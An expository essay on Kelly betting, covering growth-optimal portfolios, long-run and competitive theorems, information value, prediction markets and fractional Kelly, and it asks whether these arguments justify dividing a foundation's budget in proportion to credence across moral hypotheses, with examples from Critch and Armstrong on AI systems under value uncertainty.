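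Real gamblers don't know p. Despons and colleagues analyse one who starts with equal stakes and then learns from the results, staking a fraction (n_i + 1)/(t + M) on horse i after t races, where n_i is the number of races it has won and M is the number of horses. This gambler's average shortfall in log wealth relative to someone who knew p from the start grows only with the logarithm of the number of races, so the growth rate eventually catches up. But the gambler typically loses money first. Despons and colleagues estimate that wealth reaches its lowest point after (M − 1)/(2D(p‖r)) races, which is about 100 races for payouts of 1.5, 4 and 12, so a gambler with only slightly better information than the bookmaker has to get through a long period of losses.

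### Holding some money back

A Kelly bettor who must stake everything bets on every horse with any chance of winning, but one who can keep some cash may leave some horses out.

Consider a single bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of b per unit staked (b without a subscript is the usual symbol for these odds). If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth and keeps the rest, the expected log growth is

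p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and therefore

f = (bp − (1 − p))/b

The numerator is the expected profit per unit staked. If it is negative, the bettor shouldn't bet. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money (b = 1), f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) contrasts this with maximizing expected wealth, which means staking everything on heads however small the coin's bias toward it.

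At even money, staking 60% of wealth on heads and 40% on tails has the same payoff as staking 20% on heads and keeping the rest in cash, because the 40% on tails cancels an equal amount on heads. When the bookmaker takes no cut, a bettor can therefore hold money back by placing bets that cancel, so b = p remains correct even if cash is allowed.

If the track takes a cut, for example by lowering every payout in the three-horse race from 3 to 2.7, bets that cancel each other out lose money. Kelly's solution is to rank the horses by expected return per unit staked, p_i o_i, and add them one at a time, starting with none. At each step, the gambler divides the probability that none of the included horses wins by 1 minus the sum of 1/o_i over those horses. The smallest positive result is the fraction to keep in cash, c. The stake on each horse is p_i − c/o_i, or nothing if that is negative.

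Here the results are 1 with no horses, 0.635 with A, 0.386 with A and B, and zero with all three. The smallest positive result is 0.386, so the gambler keeps 38.6% in cash and stakes 45.7% on A, 15.7% on B and nothing on C. If C wins, the gambler still has 38.6% of their wealth, compared with 27% if they had staked 60% on A, 30% on B and 10% on C. Growth is about 14% a race, against 10% with those stakes at the same payouts.

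Each unit staked on B returns only 0.81 on average, but the gambler still backs it because it pays off when the larger bet on A loses. Kelly noted that a classical gambler, who maximizes expected winnings, would never make such a bet.

The proportional rule can fail when the gambler can hold cash, because cash pays off whichever horse wins, much as wetlands did well under two of the foundation's hypotheses. Permuter and colleagues state that if the reciprocals of the payouts sum to 1 or less, the gambler can do without cash and stake everything in proportion to the probabilities. If they sum to more than 1, it is best to keep some money back.

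### Growth-optimal portfolios

Horse races are a special case of investment in which all but one of the assets become worthless. In general, let X_i be the end-of-period value of one unit invested in asset i. A portfolio that puts a fraction b_i in each asset multiplies wealth by S = Σ b_i X_i. The *growth-optimal portfolio*, b*, is the one with the highest expected log return, E ln S, and S* is its return.

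To check whether a portfolio is growth-optimal, consider moving a small fraction of the money out of it and into asset i. This changes the expected log return at a rate of E[X_i/S*] − 1. At the best portfolio no such move can help, so

E[X_i/S*] ≤ 1 for every asset, with equality for every asset it holds

This is a case of the KKT conditions, and because the logarithm is concave, any portfolio that meets them is optimal. With the payouts of 2.7, the gambler's wealth after the race is 1.62, 0.81 or 0.386 times its starting value if A, B or C wins, respectively. The expectation is 1 for A, B and cash, and 0.1 × 2.7/0.386 = 0.7 for C, so C should get nothing. In a race without cash, the expectation for horse i is p_i o_i/(b_i o_i) = p_i/b_i, which equals 1 for every horse only when b = p.

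Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, prove that the condition is equivalent to E[S/S*] ≤ 1, where S* is the return of the growth-optimal portfolio and S is the return of any rival portfolio. In other words, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the growth-optimal investor's wealth is at most 1. The long-run and competitive theorems both depend on this inequality.

### The long-run theorems

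*Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1975) credits Daniel Bernoulli with introducing logarithmic utility around 1730, but says that only the results of Kelly and Leo Breiman clearly separated it from other utility functions as a guide to investing. Kelly proved that a gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who bets a different set of fixed fractions. He left open the case of rivals who change their fractions from race to race.

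That gap closed in 1961, when Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, compared the growth-optimal strategy with every possible rival, including those who adapt their bets to past results. The plays are independent and have the same odds and probabilities each time. Let S_n be the rival's wealth after n plays and S*_n the growth-optimal bettor's. Breiman proved two things about the ratio:

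- With probability 1, S_n/S*_n settles down to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1.
- For rivals who never risk losing everything in a single play, S*_n/S_n grows without bound exactly when the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth, added up over all plays, come to infinity.

The second result applies to any bettor who keeps making the same mistake. A rival who always stakes 50/30/20 in the three-horse race has a shortfall of 0.04 per race. After 100 races, the Kelly bettor typically has 55 times as much money as the rival, and the ratio keeps growing.

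But a rival who differs from the Kelly bettor only for a while may never fall behind. Suppose the rival puts everything on A in the first race and then copies the Kelly bettor's fractions forever. If A wins, which happens 60% of the time, the rival has 3 units to the Kelly bettor's 1.8 and will always be two-thirds richer. Otherwise the rival has nothing. The expected value of the limiting ratio is 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, the maximum under Breiman's first result. So the popular claim that a Kelly bettor ends up richer than everyone else with probability 1 is false without a condition on the rival.

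Breiman also studied how long a bettor takes to reach a target. For games in which money can grow, and under a mild technical condition, the average number of extra plays a rival needs approaches the rival's total expected shortfall divided by G* as the target rises. For example, someone who stakes 50/30/20 for the first ten races and then switches to 60/30/10 has a total shortfall of 0.4 and reaches a distant target about two races late. A rival may reach nearer targets sooner on average, but never by more than a fixed number of plays.

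The best strategy for reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of plays can be quite different from the growth-optimal one. For bets on a biased coin, Breiman describes a strategy that steers the bettor's wealth towards certain favourable amounts and has the highest chance of reaching the target. The growth-optimal strategy is less likely to reach it, although the difference disappears as the number of tosses grows.

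Investors can't assume that every year's returns have the same distribution. Algoet and Cover (1988) drop this assumption in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*. Their investor maximizes expected log return each period, given everything that has happened so far. No matter how the returns depend on one another, the ratio of a rival's wealth to this investor's can't keep growing exponentially. A rival may still lead by a constant factor, like the lucky gambler above.

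### Beating one opponent once

A different theorem applies to a single play. Two investors start with one unit each, and each tries to finish with at least as much as the other. The growth-optimal portfolio doesn't win this game on its own. In the race with payouts of 3, suppose the Kelly bettor stakes 60% on A, 30% on B and 10% on C, while an opponent stakes 61%, 31% and 8%. The opponent finishes slightly ahead if A or B wins, which happens 90% of the time, and 20% behind if C wins.

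Bell and Cover (2011), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, let each player begin with a fair gamble on their unit of capital. The best strategy is to exchange the unit for a random amount distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, then invest that amount in the growth-optimal portfolio. This gives a player at least an even chance of ending with more money than any opponent.

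To prove this, let Y be the opponent's final wealth divided by S*. Y is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 because E[S/S*] ≤ 1, even if the opponent makes a fair gamble beforehand. The chance that a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 falls below Y is at most Y/2, so on average it is at most one half. Against 61/31/8, the chance is exactly one half.

The later paper extends this to any contest in which the payoff depends on the ratio of the players' final wealth and never falls as that ratio rises. The initial gamble depends on the kind of contest, but the portfolio is always the growth-optimal one. For some payoffs, including the expected ratio itself, no initial gamble is needed. The result also holds over several periods, even when each player can see how the other is doing. It therefore doesn't require a long run, but it does assume that the players care only about their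 relative wealth.

### What a tip is worth

Suppose the gambler gets a signal Y before each race, correct or not, and knows how reliable it is. The gambler should now bet in proportion to the probabilities given the signal. The same derivation gives a growth rate of Σ p_i ln o_i − H(X|Y), where X is the winner and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after hearing the signal. Subtracting the growth rate without the signal gives

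H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X; Y)

This is the *mutual information* between the signal and the winner, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The odds cancel out, so if the track takes no cut, a tip adds the same amount to log growth whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

Suppose a stable hand tells the gambler before each race whether C will win, but doesn't know which of A and B will win if C loses. The gambler stakes everything on C when C will win, and otherwise two-thirds on A and one-third on B. With payouts of 3, the growth rate rises from 0.201 to 0.526, or from 22% to 69% a race. The increase, 0.325, is the mutual information between the tip and the winner. A stable hand who knew the winner would raise the growth rate by the full entropy, 0.898, which is also what the foundation would gain in log utility from learning which hypothesis is true.

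Kelly's example was a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a wire and can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler's money doubles with every game. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximizes expected wealth, but the gambler eventually goes broke with probability 1. With a wire that is right 75% of the time, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run, by about 14% a game, when half of it is bet each time.

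When races aren't independent, past results provide some of the information in a tip. Permuter and colleagues show that the value of tips that arrive race by race is then a related quantity, *directed information*. In one of their examples, two horses race repeatedly and the last winner is more likely to win again. If it does so 80% of the time, a tip that is right 75% of the time raises growth by about 9% a race, compared with 14% when the horses are evenly matched and past races don't help predict the winner.

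### How wealth follows Bayes' rule

Kelly betting is also connected to learning, as an example by Scott Garrabrant shows. Nora and Sam each have 100 dollars and can bet on a coin at even money. Nora thinks it has a 60% chance of landing heads, and Sam thinks it has a 90% chance of landing tails. Lee has 200 dollars and thinks Nora and Sam are equally likely to be right, so Lee's probability of tails is 65%.

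| Bettor | Money at start | First bet | Money after heads | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 100 | 20 on heads | 120 | 24 on heads |
| Sam | 100 | 80 on tails | 20 | 16 on tails |
| Lee | 200 | 60 on tails | 140 | 8 on heads |

Nora's and Sam's first bets net to 60 dollars on tails, the same as Lee's bet. After the coin lands heads, they have 140 dollars between them, as does Lee. Heads was six times as probable on Nora's view as on Sam's, so Bayes' rule takes Lee's odds on the two views from 1:1 to 6:1, which is now also the ratio of Nora's money to Sam's. Lee's new probability of heads is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, and Lee's second bet, 8 dollars on heads, again equals Nora's and Sam's net bet.

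Nora and Sam haven't changed their minds, but money has moved from the bettor who was more wrong to the one who was less wrong, so together they bet like one person who is learning. If all three had maximized expected money, Nora and Sam's combined bet would have failed to match Lee's on the first toss, because their 100-dollar bets would have cancelled while Lee bet 200 dollars on tails.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the general result for a market in which bettors trade with one another. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if some event happens, so its price can be read as a probability. If every trader is a Kelly bettor and takes the price as given, the price that balances supply and demand is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth:

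P = Σ w_i p_i

where w_i is trader i's share of all the money. If the event happens, trader i's share becomes w_i p_i/P. That is Bayes' rule with wealth shares as the prior probabilities that each trader is right.

The market's forecasts are also never much worse than those of the trader who turns out to be best. Suppose a forecaster's score is the sum of −ln of the probability they gave to each thing that happened, so that lower is better. If trader i starts with a share w_i of the money, their share later is w_i e^(L − L_i), where L is the market's score so far and L_i is the trader's. A share can't be more than 1, so L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i). If the best forecaster started with 1% of the money, the market's score is therefore at most about 4.6 worse than theirs, however long the market runs and whatever happens.

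Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs spread between 0 and 1, betting on an event with a true probability of one half. The price followed the observed frequency very closely. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no opinion and seen the same results.

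### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers and investors find the full Kelly stake too risky. Hsieh and Barmish give an extreme example, an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time. The Kelly stake is 98% of the bettor's wealth, so one loss leaves them with 2% of it. Over 252 bets, about the number of trading days in a year, the probability of at least one loss is 92%.

A common response is *fractional Kelly betting*, in which the bettor stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. On the 60% coin, the full Kelly stake of 20% gives an expected log growth of 0.0201 per toss. Half that stake gives 0.0150, about three-quarters of the growth, with swings half as large. Staking 40%, twice the Kelly amount, makes expected log growth slightly negative.

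Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste (2020), in *Phase transitions in optimal betting strategies*, show that giving up a little growth near the Kelly point always greatly reduces risk. They also study a gambler who maximizes average growth minus a penalty proportional to its standard deviation. If the penalty is above a critical level, the best strategy is to take no risk. For the 60% coin, this happens when the gambler would give up more than about 0.2 units of growth to remove one unit of standard deviation.

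A second reason for betting less is that the bettor's probability may be wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that fractional Kelly betting deals with this in a precise way. At a market price of P, the Kelly formula for buying the contract becomes

f = (p − P)/(1 − P)

Because f is proportional to the gap between p and P, multiplying it by λ has the same effect as replacing p with

λp + (1 − λ)P

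A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is thus making a full Kelly bet using a mixture of their own probability and the market's. For the 60% coin at even money, half the Kelly stake is the full Kelly stake of someone who thinks the probability of heads is 55%. In the race with payouts of 3, the bookmaker's implied probabilities are a third each, so a half-Kelly bettor splits their bankroll about 47/32/22.

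Giving weight to the market is often wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest, the unweighted average of all predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. But a fixed λ doesn't respond to results. A bettor who consistently beats the market has evidence for trusting their own judgement more. A Bayesian who began with 50% confidence in the market would therefore lower that confidence, but someone who always bets half the Kelly amount would keep deferring to the market to the same degree.

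Beygelzimer and colleagues' remedy is to treat the bettor and the market as competing forecasters, raising λ when the bettor outperforms the market and lowering it when the bettor does worse. If the two start with equal weight, the guarantee for prediction markets applies too. The bettor can lose at most half of their money, because the half that follows the market never makes or loses anything.

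## Which arguments for Kelly betting apply to uncertainty about values

Gamblers and economists agree about the mathematics of Kelly betting but still argue about why anyone should bet that way. Bell and Cover wrote that maximizing the expected log return follows from its long-run and competitive advantages and "has nothing to do with utility theory". SimonM quoted them in the LessWrong post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* to argue that Kelly betting is really about repeated bets. Abram Demski replied in March 2021, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, that any good argument for the formula assumes logarithmic utility at some point.

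If SimonM is right, the trustees might be able to adopt the 60/30/10 split without knowing how fast returns diminish. But value uncertainty differs from a series of races because the true hypothesis is the same every year, the trustees may never find out which one it is, and spending money on the right cause doesn't increase their later budget.

### Long-run growth

The best-known argument for Kelly betting is that a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who keeps betting differently. The economist Paul Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, accepted this but denied that it makes Kelly betting the best strategy. His counterexample was a bettor whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root.

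On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a square-root bettor does best by staking 38% of their wealth on each toss, compared with 20% for a Kelly bettor. After 1,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor has about a 99.9% chance of being richer. The square-root bettor would still refuse to switch, because their larger stakes would win huge sums in a few very lucky runs. By their utility function, using the Kelly stakes throughout is as bad as dividing their starting money by more than 11,000. With more tosses, the Kelly bettor's lead becomes more certain and the square-root bettor's loss from switching grows.

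Samuelson conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that the log maximizer would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) defends Kelly investing in practice but calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. Ziemba simulated 1,000 Kelly bettors who each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% per unit staked. Their median final wealth was about 17,000, and the lowest was 18.

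If the true value hypothesis never changes, the Kelly split isn't even almost certain to win. Suppose the same horse wins every race, the gambler doesn't know which, and each race pays 3 per unit staked. If horse i is the winner, n races multiply the gambler's wealth by (3b_i)^n, so the average log growth per race is

(1/n) ln (3b_i)^n = ln(3b_i)

however many races there are. With stakes of 60/30/10, it is 0.59 with probability 0.6, −0.11 with probability 0.3 and −1.20 with probability 0.1. In ordinary races the average settles at its expected value, 0.201. Here it can never be 0.201, because the law of large numbers averages many independent draws and there has been only one.

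If the gambler sees the result of the first race, they can put everything on the winning horse from then on, so they make only one bet under uncertainty. If they never see a result, they make the same bet over and over.

### Typical outcomes

SimonM also argues that people should consider what usually happens. A stock that rises 50% or falls 40% each day, with equal probability, gains 5% a day on average. But one rise and one fall leave an investor with 90% of their money, so someone who keeps everything in the stock typically loses. John Wentworth, whom Demski quotes, points out that the Kelly rule also maximizes the most probable outcome, the median and every other fixed percentile of wealth. This holds in the limit of many independent bets.

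Demski objects that an agent who maximizes the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He imagines 100 tosses of a fair coin in which heads triples the stake. A player who starts with 100 dollars and always bets half their money ends with 100 dollars after exactly 50 heads, 400 after 51 and 25 after 49. The last two results are each almost as likely as the first and average 212.50 dollars, so planning for exactly 50 heads undervalues the strategy if the player cares about expected money.

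With a single unknown hypothesis, the best split depends on the percentile, and it is never 60/30/10. If the trustees want to maximize the number of useful units they have at least a 50% chance of achieving, they should give everything to A. If they want an 80% chance, they should give half each to A and B, which together have a probability of 0.9. For a 95% chance, they have to cover all three hypotheses, and equal thirds is best.

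### Averaging over time

The physicist Ole Peters defends Kelly betting with an approach known as ergodicity economics. Averaging over possibilities makes sense for an insurer with thousands of policies, because all the possibilities happen to someone. A single person lives through one sequence of events, so Peters thinks they should care about their average result over time. When each bet multiplies wealth by a random factor, the time-average growth rate of wealth is the expected logarithm of that factor. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* notes that judging gambles by this growth rate is mathematically equivalent to using Bernoulli's logarithmic utility.

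Demski's main objection is that Peters's theory doesn't justify its choice of what to average. Profits can grow without limit, so Peters averages the ratio of wealth in one round to wealth in the round before. Choosing ratios over differences has the same effect as choosing a logarithm. Samuelson made a similar objection in 1971, calling the criterion of maximizing average compound return arbitrary. Demski also points out that someone who faces a single decision has to imagine that it belongs to an endless game, since everyone eventually dies and no real game is endless.

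One reply is that a quantity that adds up over bets isn't an arbitrary choice. If people don't care what order their bets come in, their preferences can be written as a function of a sum with one term for each bet. But this condition doesn't single out logarithmic utility. The square root of final wealth is also a function of the sum of the logs, so it doesn't depend on the order of the bets either.

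The theory itself is a reason against Kelly betting when spending on values, because linear utility maximizes growth over time when gains add up. As the theory predicts, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found in an experiment that people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when their wealth rose and fell by fixed amounts.

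The trustees' useful units add up from year to year but don't compound. Spending 100 units a year on clinics doesn't increase the next year's budget, even if A is true. The trustees could invest some of the money, but their returns wouldn't depend on which hypothesis is true. They are like Kelly's man with his weekly dollar. If the true hypothesis were drawn again each year, the time average would favour giving everything to A. If it is fixed, a 60/30/10 split has a time average of 60, 30 or 10 useful units a year, depending on which hypothesis is true. To choose a split, the trustees have to average over these three possibilities, which is what Peters wanted to avoid.

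### Beating rivals

One of the reasons SimonM lists for Kelly betting is that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. For a single bet, this is true only with the initial fair gamble in Bell and Cover's theorem. Demski still considers this competitive argument the only one on the list that is neither mistaken nor a disguised appeal to logarithmic utility, because many people want to be the richest person they know.

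Part of this argument does apply to value uncertainty. If the trustees split their budget in proportion to credence and a rival foundation splits the same budget differently, the ratio of the rival's useful units to the trustees' has an expected value of 1, as it does for bets on horses. No rival can therefore expect to do better by this measure. If the trustees instead chose equal thirds, a rival who gave everything to A would have an expected ratio of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The result holds for a single decision, even if nobody ever learns which hypothesis is true.

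But this argument applies only if the trustees care about the ratio. If they care about the difference in useful units, a rival who gives everything to A would beat them by 60 − 46 = 14 on average. Ratios matter to someone who thinks every doubling is equally important, which is what logarithmic utility assumes. The trustees also have no obvious rival. Kelly bettors might come to dominate a market because winners have more to bet next time, but a foundation doesn't gain money by being right about values.

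### Whether many bets make utility logarithmic

Demski had hoped to show that people with many kinds of utility function would end up betting like Kelly bettors if they had enough bets ahead of them. Future bets can change how much money is worth now. Suppose someone cares only about having the 5 dollars they need for a bus. Having 2.50 dollars is worthless to them, but if a stranger offers a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin, it becomes worth half as much as having the fare. Perhaps a long series of bets would reshape most utility functions into something like a logarithm.

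SimonM's post had cited a result that rules this out. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, asked which utility functions are *myopic*, meaning that the agent can make each decision as if it were the last. Demski reports that the answer includes power functions as well as the logarithm. With the square root, for example, two independent bets that multiply wealth x by S_1 and S_2 give

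E√(S_1 S_2 x) = E√S_1 × E√S_2 × √x

The first two factors don't depend on x, so money is still worth its square root, up to a constant, however many bets lie ahead. SimonM replies that people don't know their own utility functions but do know that they want to be able to repeat their actions without risking ruin. Demski accepts this as a reason to use Kelly as a rule of thumb.

The logarithm does have the advantage that an investor with logarithmic utility can treat each bet as the last even if the bets depend on one another, as Ferguson and Gilstein (1985) prove in *A General Investment Model*. For other power utilities, their proof needs a form of independence. Their example is a series of even-money bets on a coin whose bias is fixed but unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. A square-root bettor stakes nothing with one toss left, but 97% of their wealth with 14 left, because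 they want as much money as possible to bet with if the bias turns out to be strongly in their favour. A more cautious bettor, with utility −1/x, stakes less when more tosses remain. If they think the chance of winning is two-thirds, they stake 17% with one toss left and about 1% with 18 left.

The same thing happens with horses. Suppose one unknown horse wins every race, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gambler's winnings are reinvested, and the gambler sees no results until the end. The best stakes are:

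| Number of races | Square root of wealth | Logarithm of wealth | −1/wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 47 / 33 / 19 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 43 / 34 / 23 |
| 9 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 36 / 34 / 30 |

As the number of races grows, bettors who are bolder than a log bettor back only the favourite, and more cautious ones approach equal stakes. Repetition therefore moves both groups further from the proportional split. Only someone who already has logarithmic utility chooses that split however many races there are.

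### Logarithmic utility as a fact about preferences

By the end of his post, Demski thinks the remaining case for Kelly betting is that people's utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money, citing research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers on income and well-being. But Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, thinks most people probably don't have logarithmic utility.

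*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a March 2026 post, argues that logarithmic utility makes most people too cautious. Its example is a game that doubles the stake with probability ¾ and loses it otherwise, for which the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. According to the post, treating bankruptcy as infinitely bad makes little sense for a newly qualified doctor with decades of earnings ahead. If future earnings add 20% to her wealth, the best stake is 60% of her current wealth, and if they exceed her current wealth, she should bet everything she has now.

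The post's author also asks readers to choose between a certain 10,000 dollars and a coin toss for 100 dollars or 1 million. Logarithmic utility ranks these options equally, since 10,000 is a hundred times 100 and a hundredth of 1 million. The author thinks someone with a safety net should clearly prefer the coin toss. A commenter replies that people may still value their total wealth logarithmically, as long as that total includes future earnings. This has the same form as the foundation's ln(c + x), with future earnings in place of the money a cause already has.

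Unlike the arguments from repeated betting, this one works for a single decision. If utility is logarithmic under each hypothesis and the hypotheses have equal weight, the 60/30/10 split follows, even if no one ever learns which hypothesis is true. But people's feelings about their own income are poor evidence that utility is logarithmic here. That depends on how much good a second clinic does compared with the first if only human health is valuable, and how much a second sanctuary does compared with the first if only animals matter. Returns may fall quickly in one case and slowly in the other. The trustees therefore need evidence about clinics and sanctuaries, and a judgement about what each hypothesis counts as good.

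### Many independent questions about value

A defender of the Kelly argument could reply that agents face many questions about value, and that the law of large numbers does apply if the answers are independent. The trustees, for example, may also have to decide whether insects can suffer, whether a species matters apart from its members, and how much to care about people who don't exist yet.

*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* shows why this may not help. In its example, Alice and Bob each have 100 dollars in a casino. Alice can buy 100 one-dollar tickets, each with an independent 60% chance of paying 2 dollars. She should buy them all, because she will probably end up with about 120 dollars. Bob can buy only one ticket at a time, at any price, with the same odds. This is the 60% coin again, and with Kelly stakes his money grows by about 2% a round.

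An agent that faces many value questions is in Alice's position if the good it does adds up across them. Suppose the trustees face 100 independent questions, each with a separate budget of 100 units and three answers with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Backing the favourite every time yields about 6,000 useful units, and splitting each budget in proportion to credence yields about 4,600. The chance that the proportional split does better is less than 1 in 10,000. The total varies so little that even trustees whose utility is the square root of the total should back the favourites.

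Samuelson warned in *Risk and Uncertainty* that making a long series of good bets also makes the improbable worst loss very large. Ross (1999) answers that accepting such a series is still consistent with expected utility and quite usual. The warning matters more if the questions aren't independent. Someone who is wrong about insects is probably more likely to be wrong about fish, and if all the answers depend on a single underlying question, the agent is effectively making one bet.

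If the worth of the answers multiplied, so that neglecting one true value spoiled everything else, the logarithm of the total would be a sum over the questions, and the proportional split would almost certainly do better in the long run. But having many questions doesn't justify assuming that values combine this way.

### When value hypotheses also make predictions

People with different values often disagree about facts too. Andrew Critch studied what an AI system should do if it serves several people who differ in both ways. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one person, by their own beliefs and values, without being worse for another. Critch proved that any such policy gives each person an initial weight and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. After each observation, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had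 given to what happened.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob own a cake, and each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. A light is about to turn red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree to halve the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets all of it on red and Bob gets all of it on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They should both prefer the second agreement. An AI system would carry it out by starting with equal weights on their values and, if the light turns red, changing them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

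Demski reads this as betting influence. The weights change exactly as Nora's and Sam's money did when they made Kelly bets on the coin. He finds this odd because, unlike with money, a small change in weight often makes no difference to what the system does, but at certain points it changes its choice completely. Someone betting for their own benefit would pay attention to those points, so Demski interprets the bets as made for the good of the group. A commenter gives a simpler explanation, that in examples like the cake each person selfishly prefers the deal before seeing the light. They would stop preferring it if half a cake were worth more than 27, which is also where the weighted sum switches to halving the cake.

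Now suppose supporters of the foundation's three value hypotheses disagree about whether a trial of cheap vaccines will fail. Supporters of A give failure a probability of 0.2, supporters of B 0.8, and supporters of C 0.5. If the trial fails, the weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12. With logarithmic utilities, the budget is then split 29/59/12. With linear utilities and equally productive spending, all of it moves from clinics to animals. Under Critch's theorem, the weights follow Kelly's rule, but the split also depends on the utility functions.

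B also gains influence because its supporters were right about vaccines, which is no evidence that only animals matter. Shifting influence this way makes sense as an agreement between people who want to back their own predictions. A single agent that is unsure about values has less reason to do it, unless the prediction is part of the hypothesis about values. The hypothesis that only animal welfare matters does not predict how a trial will turn out, so no trial result can change its weight.

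## How the split changes when utility is not logarithmic

If returns diminish more slowly than under logarithmic utility, the trustees should give more than 60 units to clinics, the cause they find most likely to matter. If returns diminish faster, they should move towards equal shares.

### A formula for any curvature

A standard family of utility functions covers both cases:

U_i = (a_i x_i)^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

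Here x_i is the number of units hypothesis i receives, a_i is its productivity, and γ is the *curvature*. Doubling a hypothesis's resources divides the value of its next unit by 2^γ. At γ = 0 the next unit is always worth the same, so utility is linear. At γ = 0.5 utility is proportional to a square root. At γ = 2 utility is −1/(a_i x_i), which rises towards zero as resources grow, so there is a limit to how much good they can do. The formula is undefined at γ = 1, but subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ), which doesn't affect any choice, gives an expression that approaches ln(a_i x_i) as γ approaches 1.

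Economists call this family constant relative risk aversion and use it to describe attitudes to risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences* (2025), for instance, writes r for γ and counts anyone with a positive r as risk averse.

The best split again makes the last unit equally valuable everywhere. The slope of U_i, multiplied by credence, has to equal the same price λ for every hypothesis:

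p_i a_i^(1−γ) x_i^(−γ) = λ

Solving for x_i and dropping λ, which is the same for all, gives

share of i ∝ p_i^(1/γ) × a_i^((1−γ)/γ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If all three causes are equally productive, only the credences matter, and they enter as a power. A hypothesis with twice the credence of another gets four times the units at γ = 0.5, twice at γ = 1 and 1.4 times at γ = 2.

| Curvature γ | Clinics (A) | Animals (B) | Wilderness (C) |
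|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| 5 | 39 | 34 | 27 |

As γ falls towards 0, the split approaches My Favorite Theory, and as γ grows, it approaches equal thirds. Each of the three simple rules for dividing the budget is therefore best for some curvature. If each unit does more good than the last, the equation above gives the worst split instead of the best, and the trustees should give everything to one cause.

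### A robot that is 50.1% sure

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of what linear utility implies. A robot stands in a row of squares and can move one square left or right each turn. It has 50.1% credence that what matters is the number of turns it spends on the left-hand square, and 49.9% that it is the number spent on the right-hand one. Its best policy is to go to the left-hand square and stay there forever, even though the two credences differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

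Armstrong argues that this is less unfair than it looks. Someone who cares only about the right-hand square, and doesn't yet know which hypothesis the robot will find more likely, has about an even chance of getting every turn if the robot backs the favourite. If it moves back and forth, they are certain to get less than half the turns, because the robot wastes some in the middle. They should therefore prefer that the robot back the favourite, although they will regret it if the favourite turns out to be the other square.

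He then adds a very mild form of diminishing returns. Once the robot has spent n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1. That is 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. As long as the robot discounts the future and gives both hypotheses some credence, its best policy now visits both squares infinitely often.

This is a much weaker guarantee than a proportional share. Ignoring the turns spent crossing between the squares, the robot should keep credence divided by (ln n + 1) equal on the two sides. With credences of 50.1% and 49.9%, it spends about 51.5% of its first two million turns on the left. With credences of 60% and 40%, it has spent about 52,000 turns on the left by the time it has spent 1,000 on the right. By then the less likely side has received under 2% of the turns, and its share keeps shrinking. For a 60/40 division, the value of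 the next turn would have to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Armstrong thinks people find the first robot alarming because they know their own values aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun seems worse than one with both. If he is right, the objection is to the robot's utility functions, and a developer who shares it should change those functions instead of adding a rule about fairness between hypotheses.

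### Productivity matters unless curvature is exactly 1

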